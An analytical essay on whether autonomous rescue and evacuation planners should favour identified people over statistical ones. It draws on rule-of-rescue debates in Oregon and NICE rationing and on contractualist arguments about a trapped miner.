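# Should an Autonomous Mission Planner Put a Known Person in Danger Ahead of a Larger Number of Unknown Ones?

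## Identified people, statistical people and expected-value planners

The distinction between an identified life and a statistical life comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling. An identified person is a particular person already known to be in danger, whether or not anyone knows their name. A statistical person is someone whom a choice will harm or save but whom nobody can yet pick out. People and public bodies tend to do more for identified people, even where the same money or equipment would save more lives elsewhere. The felt duty to do so is called the rule of rescue, a term that McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, credit to Jonsen. Planning software for ambulances, evacuation helicopters and drones usually sends each vehicle where the expected benefit is largest instead.

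*The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) quotes an example from Schelling. When a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers swamp the post office with small change. But hardly anyone reaches for a chequebook on hearing that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and slightly more people will die preventable deaths. The operation would prolong the girl's life by some months at most, and Schelling mentions her hair colour but doesn't name her.

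In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well, and her family received over $700,000 in donations. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) estimate that similar resources spent on preventive care for children could have saved hundreds of lives. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) gives an example of McClure's statistical counterparts: the children who will fall into wells next year if nobody caps the wells better.

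### Names, facts and concentrated risk

Jessica McClure had been named and shown on television, she was already in the well, and she was almost certain to die if nobody dug her out. These features occur together in most famous rescues, and definitions often combine them. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, quotes a definition from Cohen, Daniels and Eyal that refers to people "identified as those at high risk of great harm", which covers both being picked out and being in grave danger. Anyone writing a rule for a machine has to treat these features separately.

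A name is neither necessary nor sufficient for being identified. Żuradzki imagines five women in danger: Alice, Barbara, Cecilia, Dorothea and Eva. If the rescuer does nothing, Alice and one of the other four will die. One action would save Alice, and another would save whichever of the other four would have died. The rescuer knows all five names, but only Alice is identified, because the rescuer doesn't know which of the other four needs saving. A man clinging to a buoy is as identified as Alice, even if the rescuer doesn't know his name. Names and faces do affect how people feel, and Jenni and Loewenstein discuss them as a matter of vividness, citing Schelling's remark that "the more we know, the more we care". They think vividness is a poor basis for policy, since who gets help would then depend on media coverage.

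Not knowing who will be harmed is different from there being no fact about who will be harmed. Suppose a vaccine fails in children who carry a rare gene, about a thousand in a million, and nobody has tested for it. Which children would die is already fixed, but nobody knows who they are. Now suppose the vaccine fails at random, with a chance of one in a thousand for each child, and doctors use a safer one. Roughly a thousand children are alive who would otherwise have died, and on Żuradzki's account no fact exists, then or later, about which children they are. He reserves the word "statistical" for people in this position, and the philosopher Caspar Hare has built a moral argument on this kind of case. The wider usage, which covers anyone whom nobody can identify at the time of the choice, suits a dispatcher better, because a dispatcher cannot act on a fact that nobody has.

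Concentration of risk describes how danger is spread across a group. If 25 people out of 100 will die, each faces a risk of 0.25; if 25 out of 50,000 will die, each faces a risk of 0.0005. Jenni and Loewenstein place identified people at one end of this scale, as a group in which everyone will die without help. They also see a weakness in giving the scale moral weight, because the choice of group often depends on framing. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of a fully susceptible population, and they doubt that it makes sense to treat the two differently.

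The spread of risk also changes with what people know. A test for the rare gene would turn a risk of one in a thousand for every child into near-certain death for a thousand of them and safety for the rest. If doctors gave the same vaccine anyway, the same children would die. Hammitt and Treich (2007) make the general point in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* that information about how risk differs between people does not change aggregate expected utility, but it can change a project's value when economists calculate that value by adding up the sums that would compensate each person.

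A machine's sensors mostly register a person's position. The US Army's HH-60M evacuation helicopter carries an infrared system that locates patients by body heat, as Jenkins (2017) notes in *Using Markov Decision Processes with Heterogeneous Queueing Systems*. Detecting a warm body at a particular place is enough to make someone an identified person. Johnston (2020), writing about privacy law, calls this individuation, which means singling a person out of a crowd, and acting on them, without knowing who they are. A camera can also record a face, and a tag can transmit a name, but a planner may have no field for either. Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2026) built a drone-delivery system, described in *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management*, in which a patient's entry includes a location, a triage level, a priority weight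 and a deadline, but no name.

A sensor can measure a casualty's pulse or body temperature, but it can't measure their risk of dying or detect that they will die without help, because that death has not happened. Software instead estimates their chance of survival from the records of other patients. *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys the competing meanings of such a number and concludes that the concept remains "subtle and elusive". In practice, a survival chance of 0.30 for one casualty describes people like that casualty. Some machines receive even less information. In the simulation by Calyam and colleagues, every patient has an individual survival curve, but the drones receive only the triage weight and the time remaining.

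People can also be identified before any sensor finds them. When a family reports a hiker overdue, searchers know who is in danger but not where. The search planner in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) represents such a victim's location as a probability map based on the last known position, the terrain and records of similar incidents.

So a rule for a planner would probably have to start from a report or a detection, and an estimate that the person's chance of dying is high. Awkwardly, a better camera or one more pass over a valley would then turn statistical people into identified ones and change whom the rule favours, even though nobody's danger had changed.

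### What a planner adds up

Expected value is an average over the things that might happen, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. For an action *a*:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here *o* is a possible outcome, *P(o | a)* is the probability of that outcome if the planner takes action *a*, and *V(o)* is the outcome's value, which for rescue work can be lives saved minus lives lost. A one-in-ten chance of saving five people and an even chance of saving one both have an expected value of 0.5. The planner calculates the expected value of each available action and picks the action with the highest.

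Real missions involve a series of such choices, each affecting which options remain later. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) describes the Markov decision process as the usual tool for making them. The software has a description of the current state (which vehicles are free, which calls are waiting). It chooses an action, receives a reward according to a utility function that the designers wrote beforehand, and moves to a new state with some probability. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a choice for every state, that yields the largest expected reward over time. The calculation therefore includes people who have not yet been hurt, because a helicopter sent now is unavailable for the next call, and the lost reward counts against sending it.

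The reward is seldom a plain count of lives. *Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms* (Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a planner for moving casualties between Hawaiian islands by helicopter and ship. Its basic reward is a score per patient multiplied by the number of patients. The score is the higher of two values that fall as the transfer takes longer. The first follows a survival curve, at about 0.90 for a 90-minute transfer and about 0.50 for a 120-minute one. The second follows a straight line that represents the military need to clear casualties from the battlefield, and it is the higher value after about two hours. At 150 minutes, on the paper's formula, the line is at 0.37 and the survival curve at about 0.03. To account for future casualties, the planner simulates its options against ten generated streams of evacuation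 requests, each ten hours long, and adds in those patients' scores. The US Army has used this strategy to dispatch two real helicopters in an exercise with a manikin as the patient.

Other rewards measure lives saved even less directly. In *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026), covering more victims raises the reward, while delay, energy use and poor communications lower it. How closely "expected value" in such a system matches lives saved depends on how its designers defined the reward.

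Planners of this kind already trade off known people against unknown ones. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) describes how this happens in city ambulance services. A dispatcher knows where the current emergency is and roughly what is wrong, but knows only tendencies about future ones, such as traffic accidents clustering in some districts on Friday evenings. If few ambulances are free and the caller's condition is not urgent, the dispatcher may make the caller wait and hold the ambulances for someone who has not called yet. Jenkins's military planner can even reject a request outright to keep its helicopters for more serious casualties. The rejected casualty travels by non-medical transport, perhaps without care on the way.

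Planning ahead seems to work better than the usual alternative, which is to send the closest available unit to whoever calls. *Artificial Intelligence for Medical Evacuation in Great-Power Conflict* (Jenkins, Lunday and Robbins, 2020) cites a study in which a planner that looks ahead beat the closest-unit policy by over 30 percent on a lifesaving measure based on response time. The study used a notional scenario in Syria, so the figure shows what is possible in a model and is weaker evidence about a real campaign. The paper's own example is a single air ambulance that gets a call for a casualty whose life is not in danger, when others whose lives will be in danger are expected soon.

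In both the city queue and the air-ambulance illustration, the person who waits is the less urgent case. For the most urgent calls, dispatch rules can put the known patient first. Guigues and colleagues summarise a policy that Andersson and Värbrand proposed in 2007, which scores how well the remaining ambulances could cover each zone of a city. The dispatcher sends the ambulance whose departure reduces that cover least for lower-priority calls, but sends the closest one for the highest-priority calls, even if that leaves a gap. This is something like a rule of rescue, though Andersson and Värbrand present it as a dispatch heuristic. The hard case is one where the known person is dying and the expected harm to the unknown people is still greater.

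### One helicopter, two uses

Suppose a rescue helicopter with two crew is carrying blood to field clinics when a badly wounded casualty is reported within reach. Ambulance services do not usually pull a vehicle off one emergency for another, but *Approximate dynamic programming for the military aeromedical evacuation dispatching, preemption-rerouting, and redeployment problem* (Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday, 2021) studies planning that includes this kind of diversion.

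The casualty has a 30% chance of living if the helicopter diverts and will die if it does not. Diverting exposes each of the two crew to a 5% risk of death. If the helicopter carries on, the blood will save an average of 0.50 lives among patients whom nobody can yet identify. These could be, for example, fifty people who will pass through the clinics in the coming days, each with a chance of survival one percentage point higher because the blood is there. No other aircraft is free, the blood will arrive too late if the helicopter diverts, and the delivery flight carries negligible risk.

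If every life counts as one, diverting is worth 0.30 − (2 × 0.05) = 0.20 lives and carrying on is worth 0.50, so the planner does not divert.

The danger to the crew does not change the result. With no crew aboard, the comparison would be 0.30 for the casualty against 0.50 for the blood, and the blood would still come out ahead. The expected loss is 0.10 deaths whether the two crew members would die separately or together in one crash. For expected value alone to justify sending the helicopter, the casualty's chance would have to be above 0.60, or the blood would have to be worth less than 0.20.

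The example separates being known by name from being at high risk, which famous rescues blur together. The crew have names and colleagues, but each faces only a 5% risk. The casualty may be known only from a heat signature and a radio report, and faces near-certain death. The clinic patients are statistical people. If having a name gave someone a claim to priority, the crew would have a stronger claim than the casualty.

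The comparison also depends on when it is made. Judged ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, delivering the blood is the better use of the flight. Judged ex post, by how people in fact fare, there is about a 60% probability that the delivery saves nobody, if the fifty chances are independent. If it does save someone, it may be impossible to say who, while the casualty's family will know exactly whom the helicopter left behind. But the casualty would most likely have died even if the helicopter had diverted.

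If the planner should divert anyway, its designers need to give it a rescue duty, a rule that gives an identified person more than their share of the expected-value sum. The rule could be a hard constraint, which the planner may not break for any gain in expected value, or extra weight on the casualty's survival. Jenkins, Lunday and Robbins would keep a human decision-maker in the loop, but this doesn't settle whether that person should choose to divert.

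The crew bear part of the burden of a rescue, and the clinic patients lose what the same flight would have achieved in its best other use. Patients also lose out when NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, recommends a new technology. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* describes these patients as "entirely unidentifiable", because NICE does not know what its recommendations will displace. The designers of a planner can see the loss, because the program outputs the 0.50. Each time a rescue duty overrides that figure in a case like this one, the expected loss is 0.30 of a life.

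## Health-care rationing in Oregon and England

The American medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named the rule of rescue in a 1986 paper, "Bentham in a box". The title refers to Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who proposed to settle public questions by calculating pleasures and pains, and whose mummified body sits in a glass case at University College London. Jonsen, who had taken part in assessments of medical technologies, thought that assessors were unknowingly repeating Bentham's project when they worked out how a scanner or a heart operation affected illness and death, and compared its cost with that of the alternatives. According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, he saw that decision-makers would refuse a life-improving treatment because it was inefficient, but would not refuse a life-saving one for that reason alone.

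One of Jonsen's examples was the artificial heart, which might give four more years to some 25,000 people a year, to the detriment of "invisible multitudes" who die of other conditions. He described the urge to rescue as a compulsion "more instinctive than rational" (quoted in Charlton 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*), but he doubted that even a zealous utilitarian could remove it from health-care decisions, and events in Oregon soon gave his doubt some support.

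### Oregon's list

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most transplants through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. John Kitzhaber, then a state senator, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked access even to basic care. The same year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Medicaid refused to fund a bone marrow transplant. Television covered the case widely. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) credits the public outrage with prompting reform. The legislature still chose to extend basic cover to many people instead of paying for expensive procedures for a few.

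A state commission then set out to rank pairs of conditions and treatments, so that Oregon could fund everything above a cutoff. Its 1990 list ranked them by cost-effectiveness, the cost per unit of health gained. Surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, ranked about the same as dental caps. This can happen even when the data are good, because the score is a ratio. A treatment that does a hundredth as much good as surgery at a hundredth of the cost gets the same score.

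The commissioners found the result counterintuitive and stopped basing the list on cost-effectiveness alone. Some experts blamed measurement errors. David Hadorn argued in 1991 that the method itself was at fault because it left out the rule of rescue. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* quotes his view that people "cannot stand idly by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened". Hadorn was probably right that accuracy alone would not have fixed the method. Better data might well have moved appendicitis up the list, but some other life-saving operation could still have ranked level with a minor treatment.

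But his diagnosis conflates two things. Coby Howard was an identified person, whereas the appendicitis patients on the list were whoever would fall ill next. Rulli and Millum find the same two components in the rule of rescue, which puts a large benefit to a few people ahead of smaller benefits to many, and identifiable people ahead of unidentified ones. The objection to the dental caps needs only the first component. A planner could apply that component without considering identity, by not letting many minor injuries outweigh a life. That would not help the casualty in the helicopter example, because the blood saves lives too.

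The commission rebuilt the list around 17 categories of health problem, which it ranked by 13 criteria, including life expectancy, quality of life and cost-effectiveness. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Those that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commissioners ordered treatments using outcome data and their own sense of what was reasonable. Dixon and Welch (1991), in *Priority setting*, count 714 pairs in the finished ranking. The ranking is close to lexicographic priority, in which a second aim only breaks ties in the first, but the commissioners' discretion made it less rigid.

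### NICE and its Citizens Council

England's health service has a fixed budget at any one time. To judge whether a new treatment is worth funding, NICE measures its benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, so five years at half quality count as 2.5 QALYs. If a new treatment costs £10,000 more than existing care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for one year, it costs £20,000 per QALY. NICE compares that figure with a threshold meant to reflect what the money would achieve elsewhere in the service.

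In 2006 NICE asked its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, whether it should take account of the rule of rescue. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) reports that 21 of the 27 members wanted to apply it in exceptional cases. The other six opposed any exceptions because, they argued, the health service has no duty to save life at any cost and owes a duty to groups as well as individuals. The members found the term "rule of rescue" unhelpful and replaced it with "exceptional case". The factors they listed for NICE to consider include whether the treatment would prevent immediate loss of life, whether other patient groups would demand the same, and whether people would think less of a society that seemed inhumane, but not whether the patient can be identified.

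NICE rejected the advice. BioEdge's *British government tightens purse for drugs* quotes the council's plea for people in "desperate and exceptional circumstances" and NICE's reply that applying the rule may leave other people without the care they need. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* adds that the drug industry had been pressing NICE to disregard cost in such cases. In principles published in 2020, NICE still said it "cannot apply" the rule. As of May 2026, NICE's *Our principles* commits it to balancing the greatest overall benefit against fairness and respect for individual choice.

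A year after the 2008 refusal, however, NICE began giving extra weight to life-extending treatments for people near death, which raised the highest acceptable price from £30,000 to £50,000 per QALY. In 2022 it replaced this with a "severity modifier", which multiplies the QALYs from treating a severe condition by 1.2 or 1.7. The 1.7 multiplier applies if patients would lose at least 18 QALYs to their condition, or at least 95% of the QALYs they would otherwise have. NICE assesses treatments for very rare diseases in a separate programme with much higher thresholds. In April 2026 it raised its standard threshold but not the one for very rare diseases.

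| Type of treatment in 2026 | Highest price NICE normally accepts per QALY |
|---|---|
| Standard | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| Severe condition, weight 1.2 | equivalent to £30,000 to £42,000 |
| Severe condition, weight 1.7 | equivalent to £42,500 to £59,500 |
| Very rare disease | £100,000 to £300,000 |

*Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), from the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, traces the increase to a trade deal between Britain and the United States. The increase did not come from new evidence about what the health service gives up. Regulations that the UK government (2026) laid in March let ministers direct NICE on the standard threshold.

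The severity modifier resembles Oregon's correction. It favours people who stand to lose more health, whether or not anyone can identify them. The programme for very rare diseases comes closer to the rule of rescue. Charlton found that NICE had recommended all 13 drugs the programme had appraised by 2021, after provisionally rejecting several. The patient groups were tiny (in one case the manufacturer expected to treat a single patient a year), and patients and carers described their experiences to the committees. Charlton estimates that it actually costs the health service between £5,000 and £15,000 to produce a QALY, so each QALY gained at the programme's prices probably displaces between 6 and 60 elsewhere.

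Charlton concludes that NICE acts in line with the rule, though probably not because of it. NICE's stated reasons include the vulnerability of very small patient groups, the difficulty of gathering evidence about them and the need to give manufacturers a return. Charlton thinks these reasons do not fully explain such a large exception, and that concern for identifiable victims may also have influenced NICE. Charlton seems right about the programme's effect, but NICE's motive is harder to establish.

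### Objections to the rule, and replies

Tony Hope, an Oxford medical ethicist, described in 2001 what a health authority gives up by following the rule. He imagined a preventive drug that reduces deaths in a group of 2,000 people from 100 to 99, at £20,000 per year of life saved. The alternative is a rescue treatment, at £50,000 per year of life saved, for patients who will almost certainly die within a year without it and will probably be cured with it. A million pounds buys 50 years of life through prevention and 20 through rescue. Hope considered six reasons for funding the rescue and refusing the drug, and rejected all of them.

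One of the six reasons was that rescues are rare enough for society to afford. Hope replied that people who approve of an expensive search for a lost yachtsman imagine the money coming from luxuries, whereas a health authority with a fixed budget must take it from other patients' treatment, and some of them die as a result. An evacuation fleet is in the same position because it has a limited number of aircraft on a given day. Another reason was that leaving an identifiable person to die is callous. Hope thought the same charge could be made against favouring rescue, which shows a lack of imagination about the larger number who die unseen. The argument he took most seriously was the contractualist one that a tiny reduction in risk is only a tiny benefit to each person, but he rejected that too.

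McKie and Richardson argue in *The rule of rescue* that rescues increase well-being by strengthening people's belief that their community values life. A utilitarian could accept this reply, but the benefit would then belong in the expected-value sum, if it can be measured, and would not need a separate rule. McKie and Richardson also concede that fairness counts against the rule, because being identifiable does not seem a relevant reason to treat people differently.

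Hope's opponents can also appeal to democracy, citing the Citizens Council's vote of 21 to 6. Hope insisted that anyone asking the public must make clear that more lives would be lost overall, and doubted that even an informed mandate would be enough. A public dialogue that NICE commissioned in 2025 suggests that such information affects people's views. Thirty people took part, and 23 of them completed all four workshops. Few had realised at the outset that a newly approved treatment displaces other care. Many initially favoured extra weight for severe conditions, but after learning about the displaced care, many wanted NICE to use it infrequently and for highly effective treatments. The group was too small to represent the country, and it discussed severity rather than identifiability. Still, a survey that leaves out the opportunity cost is poor evidence that the public wants a rescue duty.

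Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya took a more limited position in 2008. They accept that a humane society should allow exceptional departures from cost-effectiveness in clinical decisions about identified individuals, but they doubt that national policy should exempt one group of unidentified people from opportunity costs at everyone else's expense. A NICE recommendation covers all future patients with a condition, many of whom have not yet fallen ill, although with the rarest diseases some beneficiaries may be present when NICE makes its decision. Charlton replies that eligibility for a drug already sets its beneficiaries apart from other patients, and that Jonsen himself applied the rule to thousands of heart patients.

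Charlton's reply works for current patients but is weaker for people doctors will diagnose in ten years. The same issue arises with a planner, because its designers write the rescue duty before anyone is in danger, when every future casualty is a statistical person, but the software applies the duty to somebody it has found. Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya's view supports letting a dispatcher make an exception for a particular casualty more strongly than it supports building one into every mission in advance.

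In 2019, Weyma Lübbe defended the rule against the charges that it discriminates against statistical lives and shows a lack of benevolence. Lübbe thinks the debate has focused too much on the number of deaths, and should ask which aspects of those outcomes we can attribute to a person deciding in a particular situation. For instance, if the helicopter flies past the casualty, the death seems to follow more directly from the dispatcher's decision than a death at one of the clinics would, because a death at a clinic also depends on who arrives and what else the clinic has in stock. But a dispatcher who has seen the planner's estimate of the loss at the clinics will find this defence harder to use.

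### Duties of institutions and professionals

Rulli and Millum call the rule of rescue "indefensible" because they cannot find a meaning of "identifiable" that would justify it. The word can't mean that the rescuer knows who someone is, since a passer-by must save a drowning child who is a stranger. It also can't mean that the person is nearby and easy to single out, since the malnourished street children of Calcutta meet that description, yet most people regard helping them as charity and not as a duty. They argue that the only remaining meaning is that the victim's need is salient, which is a fact about the observer's psychology.

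The Calcutta example is not conclusive, because someone could answer that the children do have a claim to rescue and that most people wrongly ignore it. A planner can also detect that someone is in danger without feeling more sympathy for one casualty than another. Its designers would still have to meet Rulli and Millum's challenge to explain why detecting a person should strengthen that person's claim.

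They do think that other duties to rescue still hold. The most familiar is the individual duty of easy rescue, which requires anyone who can prevent a serious harm with minimal sacrifice to do so. This duty is less settled than it looks. Many people think that a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train to save a child on the tracks, even though that is more than a minimal sacrifice. There may also be so many easy opportunities to save lives that the duty never ends. For example, a malaria researcher who treats a sick volunteer could treat many of the volunteer's neighbours just as easily.

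Rulli and Millum argue that institutions have their own duty of easy rescue, owed to the population they serve. This duty covers only rescues at relatively low cost, out of fairness to everyone else with a claim on the same resources, and institutions must select people by need. Professionals have more demanding duties that come with their roles. Firefighters must risk their lives, and doctors may favour their own patients up to some threshold, even if the resources would do more good elsewhere. In Oregon, Rulli and Millum suggest, the state might have been justified in refusing to pay for bone marrow transplants, while the doctor of a patient like Coby Howard might have been justified in fighting for one.

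That division of labour depends on different people setting the budget and carrying out the rescue. Rulli and Millum say that firefighters shouldn't have to check a budget before responding to each call. A planner in effect does check one, because it weighs every dispatch against all the others. It is therefore in the institution's position, and on this account it should have at most a duty of easy rescue. If nobody else can argue for the casualty, the system no longer includes the professional's duty. Giving a medic or dispatcher the authority to challenge the plan could restore it.

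### Keeping an exception narrow

Australia has tried to write down the rule of rescue as a limited exception. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) recommends which medicines the government should subsidise. PBAC's *5.4 Basis for any claim for the ‘rule of rescue’* (2016) requires that no other treatment exists in Australia, that the condition is severe, progressive and likely to cause early death, that very few patients have it, and that the medicine helps enough to count as a rescue. The committee considers the rule only if it would otherwise reject the medicine, so it always does the ordinary calculation first and the size of the exception is visible.

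PBAC keeps the rule narrow because the more often it applies, the less it can do for each medicine. An exception can easily grow, as in England, where NICE used the severity modifier in 35% of its technology appraisal decisions over two and a half years. Some participants in the 2025 dialogue took this as a sign that the standard threshold was too low, while others worried that companies would set their prices to take advantage of the modifier. Australia's narrow wording also has an awkward result, because once one medicine for a disease is available, a second cannot qualify.

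The designers of an override also have to specify whose lives get the extra weight. In the helicopter example, NICE's highest weight of 1.7 would raise the casualty's 0.30 to 0.51, just above the 0.50 lives that the blood would save, so a helicopter with no crew would divert. The risk to a crew of two would reduce the value of diverting to 0.41, and the helicopter would carry on. But the clinic patients whom the blood would save are also facing death, so a consistent severity weight would raise their 0.50 to 0.85. The weight therefore favours the casualty only if the designers don't apply it to these patients, whom nobody has identified yet.

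## The trapped miner: arguments about who has the stronger claim

A designer who counts the casualty's death for more than the deaths at the clinics needs a reason. Philosophers have looked for one by comparing the claims of the people involved. Their standard example is a mining company that can spend its money either on freeing a trapped miner or on safety work that will save more miners later.

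In 2010 an accident trapped 33 men 700 metres underground in a mine at Copiapó, Chile. Rescuers brought all of them out after 69 days, at a cost of $10 million to $20 million. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, asks whether, if only three men had been trapped, the money would have done more good in accident prevention.

Johann Frick's 2015 paper "Contractualism and Social Risk", which Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts numbers on the problem. One miner, Jones, will die unless the company pays to rescue him. The same money could instead fund safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of the hundred other people who work at the mine. Nobody else will ever work there. The safety work would save two lives on average (100 × 0.02) and the rescue would save one, so a planner that maximises expected value would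 choose the safety work. Frick thinks the company should rescue Jones.

### Comparing claims one person at a time

Frick's argument belongs to contractualism, a theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For a contractualist, an action is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as what it would do to someone in their position. They can't appeal to the total amount of good. In practice, a contractualist finds the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, then picks the option where that complaint is weakest.

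Scanlon's best-known example also involves a man named Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. Saving him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes and annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon argues that the broadcast should stop however many people are watching, because no single viewer would suffer more than fifteen minutes of annoyance. But if the strongest individual complaints on both sides are equally strong, he allows a contractualist to save the larger group.

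Whether the mine is a tie depends on what the other miners can complain about. Frick judges ex ante, by each person's prospects at the moment of choice, so a complaint about a risk is a complaint about the harm, reduced in proportion to its improbability. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People have a stronger claim to be saved from certain death than from a small risk of death. If the choice were between saving Ann from certain death and cutting Bob's risk from 3% to 1%, we should help Ann.
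2. Each of the hundred miners is in Bob's position.
3. So none of them has a claim as strong as Jones's.
4. Claims of different people do not add up.
5. So the company should rescue Jones.

A utilitarian can accept the first three steps and then multiply Bob's claim by a hundred. The disagreement is all in the fourth step.

This argument does not depend on Jones's name or face. If the rescue had only a 1% chance of working, each of the other miners would have a stronger claim than his. Rüger therefore describes the argument as a defence of favouring an identified person only when, and because, that person has the strongest claim. It also answers an objection that Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler raised in 2009, that all lives have equal worth and so nothing could justify putting identified lives first. Frick discusses their objection in the chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against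 HIV/AIDS*. On this argument, Jones has a stronger claim than Bob because he has more to lose from the decision, although their lives are worth exactly the same.

Frick also argues for judging by prospects. Suppose a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If Ann were the only child, and full health were worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the paralysing vaccine would be worth 8 to her and the risky one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. Every other child is in the same position, so the risky vaccine is the right choice for all of them, even though about a thousand will die. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Hare similarly argues that acting in one individual's expected interests is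 fine, and that many such acts may together make up an act towards a group.

This reasoning is persuasive when the same option gives everyone the best prospects. But at the mine, the rescue is better for Jones and the safety work is better for everybody else. The vaccine example supports Frick's way of measuring a complaint, but not the rule against adding complaints together, which the case for rescuing Jones depends on.

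### The miners who would die later

A contractualist can also judge ex post, by the outcome. If the company rescues Jones, on average two miners will die whom the safety work would have saved. Each of them can object that the rescue leaves them to die, just as Jones can object to the safety work. Nobody knows yet who they are, but Verweij points out that Scanlon's method uses only generic reasons, those that anyone in a given position would have. Since the complaints are equally strong, the company should save the greater number by paying for the safety work. Verweij concludes that contractualism cannot support the rule of rescue, even though it seems to favor the trapped miner.

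Otsuka (2015) defends the moral standing of these later victims in *Risking life and limb*, a chapter in the same collection as Verweij's, *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal. Small risks to many people can add up to someone's death, whereas the annoyance of a million football fans never adds up to agony for anyone. Rüger makes the same contrast with another version of the mine, where the alternative to saving Jones is a lifelong supply of aspirin for miners who get headaches from the stuffy air. However many miners take the aspirin, it spares none of them anything worse than a headache.

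Frick replies that Otsuka's side is adding up claims without admitting it. If Bob were the only other miner, his 2% risk would plainly be outweighed by Jones's certain death. But on Otsuka's view, adding ninety-nine colleagues gives Bob a full-strength complaint if he turns out to be unlucky, even though his own situation hasn't changed.

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) develops this reply with a lottery. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of a hundred million tickets, and one ticket kills its holder. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, but each ticket-holder's risk is only one in a hundred million. Suppose instead that only Bill has a ticket, and that stopping the lottery means letting ninety-nine million other people each break a finger. Letting Bill run his tiny risk seems fine, just as it is fine to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital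 although the car might kill a pedestrian. An ex post contractualist who would stop the full lottery has to say either that Bill's claim gets stronger when other people join, or that the claim against the lottery belongs to nobody in particular.

Francis's lottery is a good reason not to treat "whoever dies" as an extra person with an enormous claim. It doesn't show that two deaths are no worse than one, and Francis doesn't think so either.

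Some defenders of the ex post view deny that it condemns Jones. Rüger points out that two is only an average. If the accidents are independent, the safety work has about a 60% chance of saving at least two people, so the company is not choosing between one certain death and two certain deaths. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) describes a way to include these chances, which is to rank the possible victims from the worst-off down and discount each one's complaint by the chance that there is no such victim. At Frick's mine, the safety work has an 87% chance of saving at least one person, a 60% chance of saving at least two and a 32% chance of saving at least three. Each of these is smaller than Jones's 100%, so he has the stronger claim if only the largest complaint counts. But the whole series adds up to exactly two, because adding the chances of saving at least one person,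 at least two, and so on is another way of calculating the expected number saved. The ex post contractualist therefore has to either count only the largest complaint and rescue Jones, or add up the complaints and agree with the planner.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, finds this pattern across the literature. She argues that many contractualist principles "seem to reduce to aggregation by a different name", and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Verweij's examples show how that would happen. Livestock farming occasionally starts an epidemic, and aircraft occasionally crash on cities. If a future victim's complaint counts at full strength, it outweighs any traveller's wish to fly or diner's wish to eat cheese, so both activities would be ruled out.

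Another problem for the ex post view is that its verdict can depend on how an organisation divides up its decisions. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a remedy that carries an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death for each of them. The chance that at least one person dies is 63% if the state government decides for all forty million, but just over 1% if Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents. An ex post contractualist might let every small county use the remedy but forbid the state to do so, although each resident faces the same risk either way. A fleet with one planner for each base could likewise get different answers from a fleet with one planner for the whole region. Expected value avoids this problem because the regional total is the sum of the bases' totals.

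Still, later victims plausibly have more than a small grievance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they eventually suffer. If a miner dies next year in an accident that the safety work would have prevented, his family will not accept that he lost only two percentage points of safety. Frick could answer that what the company owes the family afterwards is separate from what it should have done beforehand.

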